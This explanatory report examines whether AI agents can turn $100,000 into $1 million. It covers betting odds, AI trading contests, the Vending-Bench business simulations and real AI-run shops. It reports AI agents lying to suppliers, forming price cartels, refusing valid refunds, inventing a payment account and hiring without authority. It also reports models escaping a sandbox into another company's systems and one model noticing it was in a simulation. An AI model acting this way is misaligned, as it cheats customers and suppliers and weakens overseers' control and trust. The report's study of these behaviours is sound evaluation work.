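A trial with real customers avoids part of this objection because it takes place in the real world, but its result would still depend on whether platforms permit automated sellers. The same agent might pass on a platform that welcomes them and fail on one that closes its account in the first week. Neither result would show how soon ordinary companies would use such agents.

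Investors' reaction to Astra fits the prediction that a declaration of AGI would have little effect. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that Huang had announced on X that AGI had arrived and that investors didn't care. This evidence is weak. Investors may already have expected a model like Astra, or they may have discounted Huang's claim because his company sells the chips that trained it.

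Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Easwaran's view that anything able to multiply money reliably will soon have wealth and power. They separate an AI's capability from its power, which depends on the accounts, tools and permissions that people give it, and they think people can keep that power limited even as capability grows. If so, an agent could pass the $100,000 test and remain under close supervision. An incident disclosed in July 2026 makes this harder to believe. According to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without having been given access.

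## Could an AI pass by luck?

An agent with no business skill could still pass the $100,000 test by gambling the money and winning. The chance of this is higher than many people would guess, but it has an upper limit that is easy to calculate.

### The one-in-ten limit

A bet is fair if people who make it repeatedly neither gain nor lose on average. Suppose 1,000 agents start with $100,000 each, or $100 million in total, and make any fair bets they like without borrowing. Because the bets are fair, the group can expect to finish with about $100 million too. Each agent that passes must hold at least $1 million of that, and no agent can finish in debt, so about 100 agents at most, or one in ten, can be expected to pass.

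If p is the chance of finishing with $1 million or more, the average finishing sum is at least p × $1,000,000. That average is $100,000, so p can't exceed 0.1. An agent can't raise the average by choosing when to bet, how much to stake or when to stop.

An agent that borrows can exceed the limit because someone else can bear the loss. Suppose a lender adds $400,000 to the agent's $100,000 and gets nothing back if the agent fails. The agent now bets $500,000 and needs $1.4 million to repay the loan and keep a million. A fair bet would succeed about 36 percent of the time. Shops often borrow this way without a bank, since some suppliers let them pay weeks after delivery.

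### A night at the roulette table

Casino bets slightly favor the house. An American roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so a double-or-nothing bet on red wins 47.4 percent of the time. An agent that bets only on red has the best chance of reaching $1 million if it stakes everything it has each time, or just the amount it still needs if that is less.

| Money in hand | Stake | After a win | After a loss | Chance of reaching $1 million |
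|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $0 | 8.2% |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $0 | 17.3% |
| $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $0 | 36.5% |
| $600,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | 56.5% |
| $800,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | 77.1% |

The chances in the last column depend on one another. P(200) is the chance of success with $200,000 in hand, and P(800) is the chance with $800,000. Two wins in a row take the agent from $200,000 to $800,000, so P(200) = 0.474 × 0.474 × P(800). From $800,000, the agent can win at once, lose and then win, or lose twice and be back at $200,000. That gives P(800) = 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.526 × P(200). Substituting the second equation into the first gives P(200) = 17.3 percent. The agent starts with $100,000 and has to win one bet to reach $200,000, so its chance of success at the start is 0.474 × 17.3 percent,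 or 8.2 percent.

The casino's advantage lowers the agent's chance of reaching $1 million by less than two percentage points because the agent makes so few bets. If it bet $10,000 at a time instead, it would make about 190 bets on average and reach $1 million roughly once in 20,000 attempts.

### From the casino to the shop

Suleyman's 2023 wording requires the agent to sell on a retail platform, so it can't play roulette. The agent can still gamble by spending the whole budget on one untested product. Most launches lose money but a few do extremely well, so an agent could pass this way by luck.

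The one-in-ten limit holds for any activity, not just coin tosses or wheels, in which an unskilled agent breaks even on average and can't lose more than it has. For example, an agent with time for two rounds of buying and selling might have to multiply its money by about 3.2 in each. If it only breaks even on average, it can do that in fewer than a third of rounds, and in both rounds in at most about a tenth of attempts.

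An unskilled seller probably loses money, though, after platform fees, advertising and unsold stock. The chance of a lucky pass in retail may therefore be far below 10 percent. It could be higher during a craze, when even careless sellers make money. If such sellers gained 50 percent on average, the limit would rise to 15 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for real shops, so 10 percent is a reasonable figure for organisers who would accept failing some skilled AIs to avoid passing lucky ones.

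### What twenty runs can show

Repeating the test helps guard against a lucky pass. An agent with a 10 percent chance of passing each run will pass twice on average over 20 runs, so two passes in 20 are weak evidence of skill. The table compares this agent with one that passes 30 percent of the time.

| Passes in 20 runs | Chance for the 10% agent | Chance for the 30% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 96% |
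| 4 or more | 13% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 58% |

Researchers often require that a result have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring by luck alone. By that standard, an agent needs five passes, which the better agent achieves about three times in four. In the remaining quarter of cases, the organisers would miss a real ability.

Twenty runs tie up $2 million, not counting computing costs. Ten runs would halve the cost, but the agent would then need four passes to meet the same standard, and the better agent would do that only 35 percent of the time.

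These figures assume the runs are independent. Twenty shops that open in the same November wouldn't have independent results, because they share one Christmas season and compete with each other if they all sell the same gadget. Smaller abilities take more runs to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a design for testing how well agents forecast events, calculates that it needs at least 50 rounds to detect a small edge over the market's forecasts, again assuming independence.

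### When only the winners report

Suppose 100 unskilled teams each try the test once, gambling as well as fair bets allow. About ten will pass. If those ten announce it and the other 90 keep quiet, the public hears true reports of ten AIs that turned $100,000 into $1 million and hears of no failures. The claim that Truth Terminal, the joking agent whose wallet passed $1 million in 2024, passed the test is hard to interpret partly because it comes without a count of similar agents that got nowhere.

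Successful trading agents may also be kept secret. In *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, the investor Alexander Izydorczyk argues that people who find a profitable agent will earn more by keeping quiet than by attracting followers. He considers the public results so far indistinguishable from random.

Teams can prevent selective reporting by registering runs in advance. Before the first order, a team would publish how many runs it plans, when they start, which model and scaffold it will use and how it will count the money. It would then report every run, including any it abandoned. If ten of 100 registered runs passed, readers would also know about the 90 that didn't.

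Some trading research already works roughly this way. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had each of nine models develop and commit to one strategy using Chinese share prices from 2022 and 2023, then tested it on 2024 prices. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) reported on entire fleets of agents trading real money, not just the best performers. The first fleet had 3,505 accounts. The second, with more than 500 agents over its lifetime, lost money and did worse than comparable human retail traders.

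Organisers could also score AIs by average profit across all runs instead of pass rate. Compare the roulette player with a shopkeeper who turns $100,000 into $300,000 every time. The roulette player passes 8.2 percent of the time and the shopkeeper never does, but the roulette player loses an average of $18,000 while the shopkeeper gains $200,000. Taking bigger risks can raise a gambler's chance of passing, but not its average profit.

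An average can still reflect luck if it covers too few runs. If an agent makes one fair bet per run, with a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million payout, its average profit over 20 runs will typically be about $67,000 above or below zero. The spread therefore has to be reported alongside the average, as *Business Arena* does when it ranks models in its simulated market by average final wealth over ten runs each.

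### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest of this kind with real money is Alpha Arena, which the startup Nof1 launched on 18 October 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies with no human help. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received the same kind of numerical market data every two or three minutes, without any news, and chose to buy, sell, hold or close a position. The models could use leverage to bet up to 20 times their stake. At that maximum, a 5 percent price move against the bet wipes out the stake.

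The contest ran for 17 days. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest, gives the final returns.

| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

The six models lost an average of 28 percent, turning a combined $60,000 into about $43,000. A report on only the winner would have shown a gain of 22 percent in under three weeks.

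The standings also depended heavily on the date. According to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025), DeepSeek led after two days with a gain of 40 percent, and Claude was third with 24 percent. By 27 October, DeepSeek and Qwen had both more than doubled their money, so both would have looked very successful if Nof1 had planned a ten-day contest.

In *Zero alpha* (2025), Magnus Ross tested whether AI models' trading profits could be luck by simulating a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and at a similar pace. The random trader matched the best model's interim profit about 10 percent of the time. But that model was the best of six, and if six independent random traders each have a 10 percent chance, at least one succeeds 47 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because traders in the same six coins aren't independent. Ross concluded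 from the final results that no model had done better than chance.

Qwen made only 43 trades and tended to use high leverage, while Gemini made 238 and kept paying fees. Fees work like the casino's advantage in roulette, so a model with no skill has a better chance of a large gain if it makes a few big bets. In early trials, fees had wiped out the small gains from frequent trading, so Nof1 introduced leverage and told the models to take fewer, larger positions. This doesn't prove that Qwen was merely lucky, but an unskilled model that traded like Qwen would have had a better chance of winning than one that traded like Gemini.

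While the season was still running, Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and acknowledged the short period and small sample. The rankings had changed from one trial run to another. The models' habits were more consistent. Claude, for example, rarely bet on a fall in prices. The season is therefore better evidence of how the models trade than of how well they do it. It also doesn't support Protos' headline, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, because a bad fortnight is no stronger evidence than a good one.

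### The later season, and other contests

Nof1 followed this with Season 1.5 in November 2025, in which eight models traded tokens tied to American technology shares for two weeks. Each model had $10,000 for each of four contests with different rules. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that about a third of the total capital was lost. Grok 4.20 had the best single result, a gain of 34.6 percent in a contest that showed the models how their rivals were doing. Across all four contests, it gained 12.1 percent. Qwen made 1,418 trades in the contest Grok won, even though a month earlier the model family had seemed to do well by trading rarely.

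Four contests per model are better than one, but all four took place in the same two weeks of the same market. Every live contest has this problem, because each trading day happens only once. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, avoided it by replaying past markets, which allows many more runs, although a model may have learned what happened next during training. Two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed that varies its answers, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 market was 8.7 points. Wang also compared the agents' individual decisions with random choices of similar shares on the same day. The agents' decisions scored 54 on a scale where chance scores 50, and none of the 91 runs showed significant skill in picking shares.

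A rising market can hide an AI's lack of skill at picking stocks. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* discusses an experiment from Tsinghua University in which five of ten models beat the Chinese share index. One of them returned 85 percent, while the index returned 37 percent. After the researchers removed the gains from the general market and from popular types of share, they found that the best model's stock-picking had added 0.2 percent and that the other nine models had lost money through theirs.

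*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a two-month live contest, in which one agent trading Tesla shares achieved a Sharpe ratio of 6.47. The Sharpe ratio divides the return above that of a safe investment by how much the returns vary, and professional investors would be very pleased with 2 over many years. Over two months, however, an agent with no skill will often score above 2 or below −2 if the ratio is annualised, as it usually is. The 6.47 is harder to explain by chance, but it was also a standout among the results for several agents and assets.

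Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, compared 11 trading contests between models. According to Business Standard, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model was profitable in only two. Someone could therefore make any of the contests look like a success by reporting only its winner. Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and he thinks the same agents would do better with a hedge fund's research and trading systems.

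Nof1's next season is meant to be longer and to include comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding. According to SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1 in May 2026, the season will also feature Nof1's own models. Nof1 would then be running a contest that includes a product it wants to sell, so a public plan fixed before the first trade would matter more than it did in 2025. Sina reported that the season had not begun as of 27 November 2026.

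## How do AI agents do in simulated businesses?

Researchers can restart a simulated business as often as their budget allows, while each day of live trading happens only once. In the best-known simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an AI agent runs a vending machine. Backlund and Petersson chose this business because each part of it is simple, and they wanted to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly over a very long stretch of work. They founded Andon Labs, which also runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

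### Inside Vending-Bench

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, which has six slots for small items and six for large ones. It searches the web for popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. These are real companies, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes their replies using facts about them. Each order must include the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later. Since the agent has no body, it instructs a second AI, standing in for a human worker or robot, to fill the machine, collect the cash and set the prices.

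Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. Once a day, the program calculates sales with a formula. GPT-4o gives every product a normal price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. Suppose a drink normally sells ten a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20 percent more, sales fall by 30 percent to seven. The program then adjusts for the weekday, month and weather, raises sales if the agent offers a sensible variety of products, and adds some random noise.

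The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it can store notes and look them up later. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, meaning its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person play for five hours with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task.

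### The first results

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average comes from five very different runs. The model increased its net worth in three of them, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In the run with its highest net worth, it kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and the growing stock counted toward that figure. That run ended with no more than $500 in cash, as did all but one of the runs by the top two models. The human result is also weak evidence because it comes from a single attempt. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely even over many attempts, but nobody tested this.

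The breakdowns usually began when the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived. On the morning of the date given in a supplier's email, it ordered the machine refilled. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the agent got an error message. A person would have waited or checked again. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". After repeated automatic messages to continue, it eventually replied that the business was physically non-existent and that its quantum state had collapsed.

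Other models failed differently after the same sort of mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It gave the supplier 30 days' notice of legal action, then kept shortening the deadline until it demanded $30,926.50 within one second. In one run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and took no action for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered. After hundreds of despairing messages, it began to narrate its situation as a story, noticed the date on an email, found that the goods had arrived and went back to selling.

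A full memory can't be the whole explanation for the agents' breakdowns. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled with the day its sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.17, where 1 would mean that the two dates rose and fell exactly together. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Still, nine averages are too few to show that a full memory plays no part. Backlund and Petersson trace most failures to an agent misreading the state of its business, which accounts for how the breakdowns start better than for why the agents couldn't drop a mistaken belief.

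### A harder version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to a full year and makes it messier, partly because of what the company learned from running real machines. Suppliers may overcharge the agent or promise one thing and deliver another. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

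Gemini 3 Pro held the record with an average of $5,478 until February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to $11,182 by July, and GPT-6 Astra had raised it to $15,515 by September. Andon Labs found that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, so the collapses of 2025 no longer seem to limit them.

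A newer model doesn't always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, well below its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol came second to Astra with $14,428, but it cost only $104 in computing fees per simulated year, against Astra's $810. The business doesn't pay these fees. If it did, Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol would shrink from nearly $1,100 to about $380.

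All of these scores are far below what Andon Labs thinks possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the company's estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, based on about $206 a day for 302 days. Astra's average is a quarter of that. The record has been rising by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But Andon Labs calculated that figure without testing human players, and it is a poor guide to how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

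Astra multiplied its starting money by 31, but comparing this with the tenfold increase in the $100,000 test is misleading. The agent gets a machine in a good spot for $2 a day, and its profit depends more on that machine than on the $500. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini $2,500 at the start of the original version, it sold only slightly more. An agent with $100,000 would have the same twelve slots to fill, and even the $63,000 strategy wouldn't double its money.

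### Rivals on the same street

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 contest knew their rivals were AIs but not which models, because they had human pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported Opus 5 as the top earner with $11,182, but that figure was its average when playing alone.

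The models earned less when they competed than when they played alone. In the September contest, Andon Labs had GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 play four games against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three and averaged $10,530, 27 percent less than it made alone. Grok made about a quarter less than it did alone, and Opus 5.5 about an eighth less.

Agents can limit such losses by agreeing not to compete. In July the agents began coordinating prices once they learned they would share a street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 4.6 had organised a similar arrangement that February, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that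 badly needed stock. American companies that fixed prices this way would be committing a crime.

### What money leaves out

Agents playing alone have also cheated suppliers and customers. Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda. It was paying $1.35, and its old supplier had refused its request for the lower price. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. If the agent bought 3,000 sodas at that price, it would save $1,050, more than a tenth of the model's average balance.

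The table shows the average balance of some models playing alone and the behavior that Andon Labs reported. Some of that behavior occurred in Arena games.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
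| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about a refund, deceived suppliers, tried to fix prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices |

The model with the highest score didn't lie, so an agent evidently doesn't need to lie to do well. But honesty may still reduce earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, went back to misbehaving, but Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that it also underperformed. These models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how much lying affects earnings. A better experiment would run the same model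 with and without an explicit ban on deception.

The instructions probably encourage some of this conduct. Under them, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year counts. In the Arena test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they also included a threat to shut down underperforming agents, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. A model might also treat a simulated shop as a game, like people who bluff at poker but are honest in business. But the agents weren't instructed to lie, and Astra didn't lie under much the same pressure.

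This is a serious problem for anyone using the score to predict how an agent would run a real company. A dollar the agent saved by finding a cheaper wholesaler counts the same as a dollar it kept by refusing a legitimate refund. In a real business, the customer can dispute the card payment, and a supplier who discovers a lie can stop delivering. Unless the simulation includes those consequences, part of a high balance may be money that a real company would later lose.

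### Other simulated companies

Several newer benchmarks try to fix particular weaknesses of this design. *MerchantBench* (2026) puts an agent in charge of an online store for 365 simulated days, with 26 tools. It tests eight models three times in each of two scaffolds, for 48 runs in total. One scaffold is a minimal loop and the other is Hermes, a ready-made agent program. Using both helps separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. The benchmark records the store's final assets, fines, customer ratings and share of orders with problems, as well as whether the agent keeps the store active throughout the year. If an agent came first on assets by neglecting customers, the results would therefore include evidence of it.

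Negotiation is another weak point, because a persuasive story can sway a language model playing a supplier. *E-Commerce Bench*, which draws on data from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall, uses fixed bargaining rules to decide every price and concession, and a language model only puts the decision into words. Two agents that make the same offers should therefore get the same terms, however persuasively one of them writes. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some of the skill a real buyer needs.

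In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) instead have AI agents play every company. Six agents run the farms, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximise its own net income. An agent in the Arena can ignore its rivals, but a roaster here has to buy beans from somebody, so the agents depend on each other even as they compete over the terms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The team, some of whom work at the accounting firm KPMG, also gave agents performance targets to see whether they would inflate their numbers, as human managers have often done. A simulation suits this test because it holds the true figures, which an auditor of a real company has to reconstruct.

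*AutoVend* (2026) spreads a vending business over several sites so that researchers can trace results to particular locations. They can also see whether an agent copes as the business grows, since one that runs a single machine well might lose track of ten.

### From the simulation to a real shop

*Business Arena* describes a tradeoff that all these designs share: a simplified market is easier to evaluate but leaves out much of what makes business hard. In the original Vending-Bench, a formula with some noise determines what shoppers buy. An agent that keeps good records can learn the formula's patterns, as Sonnet did when it noticed that sales rose at weekends. Real customers also change their minds for reasons that no formula includes. The simulated wholesaler ships goods after receiving an email with an account number, while a real one might ask who is buying, and a real bank might block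 the payment.

Simulations are also cheap to repeat. Five simulated years with Astra cost about $4,000, at $810 a run. A developer could build a similar simulation and train a model in it for thousands of simulated years, which would be impossible in a real market. Backlund and Petersson warned in their paper that developers might optimise for such benchmarks and so advance the abilities the tests were meant to detect.

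The agents may also know that the business is simulated. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reported that this model worked out that it was in a simulation, which makes its conduct hard to interpret. A model might lie only because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt, or it might suspect a safety test and behave better than it would in a real shop. In *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, a co-founder of Andon Labs cautions against dismissing the lies as play, because a person playing a video game can tell the game from real life, and it is less clear that a model can reliably do so.

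The best check is to put the same agent in a real business. Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies for this purpose by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A clean comparison is still hard to find. In December 2025, Claude ran a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal with $1,000 and was soon in financial ruin, having ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Opus 4.6 made $8,018 in the simulation two months later, but it was a newer model, so the difference can't be attributed to the setting alone.

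GPT-5.6 Sol has run both a simulated business and a real one. It averaged $9,619 over a simulated year in Vending-Bench, but in the Bottleneck Labs trial it lost $447 of real money in 24 hours and brought in no new revenue. That loss is weak evidence that the model does worse in real businesses, because the trial lasted only one day and the business was different from a vending machine. An agent in Vending-Bench would also have no sales after 24 hours, since its first delivery takes a few days to arrive.

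## What happened when AI agents ran real shops?

Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of real businesses since 2025, starting with vending machines in offices and moving on to a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents spend real money on stock and deal with customers who can argue with them. People also help each agent by carrying boxes, signing papers and sometimes correcting its mistakes, so a profit or loss means little unless we know how much they did.

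### The fridge in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging program. Its email tool couldn't reach the outside world. Andon Labs answered its messages to wholesalers without telling Claudius, and Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers were real, but the dealings with suppliers were partly simulated.

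Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It also refused requests for dangerous items and took up an employee's idea of selling unusual goods by pre-order.

Claudius was much worse at making money from what it found. One employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, and others soon wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of them and selling them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one free, and kept doing so even after a customer pointed this out. For a while it also told customers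 to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

Customers could talk Claudius into discounts, and sometimes into giving things away. It offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, which on a drink that costs $2 and sells for $3 would take 75 cents of the $1 profit. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic employees were 99 percent of its customers, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

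The strangest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, though no Sarah worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. It wrote in its notes that security had told it, in a meeting that never took place, that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human.

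Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Parts of the setup did mislead Claudius, which had been told it was using email when it was actually using Slack, but that hardly explains why it said it would wear a blazer.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. It also predicted that better tools and instructions would fix many of the failures, and it tested that prediction in the next phase.

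### Better tools and an AI boss

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on phase two, reports that the shop had largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, and a tool for setting itself reminders. Anthropic still did not let it make payments, so that a person would check every purchase.

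| Problem in phase one | Change in phase two | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | The agent always sees what it paid for an item | Loss-making weeks became rare |
| Guessing prices and delivery times | The agent has to research both before replying | Higher prices and longer, more realistic waits |
| Unpaid orders | The agent can collect payment before ordering | Less risk from dishonest customers |
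| Discounts on request | A second agent acts as chief executive | About 80 percent fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |

Anthropic rates the compulsory research among the most effective changes, and compares it to the checklists that stop employees from repeating one another's mistakes. The chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, was less successful. It set sales targets and was supposed to stop Claudius from being generous. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many. It also doubled the number of store credits.

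Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks that is why it had many of the same blind spots. The two sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic tightened their instructions. In one business message, Cash reported $2,649.20 toward a quarterly target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too little. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other branded goods and often made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

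Claudius also expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, where employees stocked the shelves.

The improvement is real, but it is hard to tell what caused it because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same months, without clearly separating the phases. The customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

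The agents remained easy to lead into bad deals. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash welcomed the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Under the proposal, the engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would exchange only the difference between $0.65 and the January price. The shop would be betting on the price of onions without selling any, and would owe $140 if the price rose to $1 a pound. Cash called off the deal after another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts.

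Claudius responded with similar haste when an employee reported shoplifting. It tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim to speak for a whole department, then announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's supervisors had to restore Cash to the role.

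Anthropic's staff were losing interest in such tricks, so the company then handed Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried the setups from both phases in their newsroom. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock and that the machine went bankrupt. The PlayStation and the live fish mentioned earlier are from this trial.

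The newsroom result makes the good weeks in the office look less reliable. Discounts there had fallen partly because the agent had better instructions, but also because customers had become bored, and the newsroom's customers were new. They also tried much harder than most people would to talk a vending machine into giving them things. An agent serving ordinary office workers might do much better than the one in the newsroom, unless one of them discovered how easily it could be persuaded.

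### A boutique with a $100,000 budget

For a harder trial, Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reported that they gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run it. Suleyman's test uses the same sum, but Luna only had to turn a profit, and had to do it from a physical shop. When Andon Market opened in April 2026, Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*).

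Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose nearly everything about the shop. It picked the stock of books, candles, games and prints, set the prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

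Andon Labs acted as Luna's human proxy, the person or company that holds accounts, signs contracts or does physical work for an AI. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Business Insider that the company signed the lease and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Fortune (2026) reported that the shop's workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. They greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

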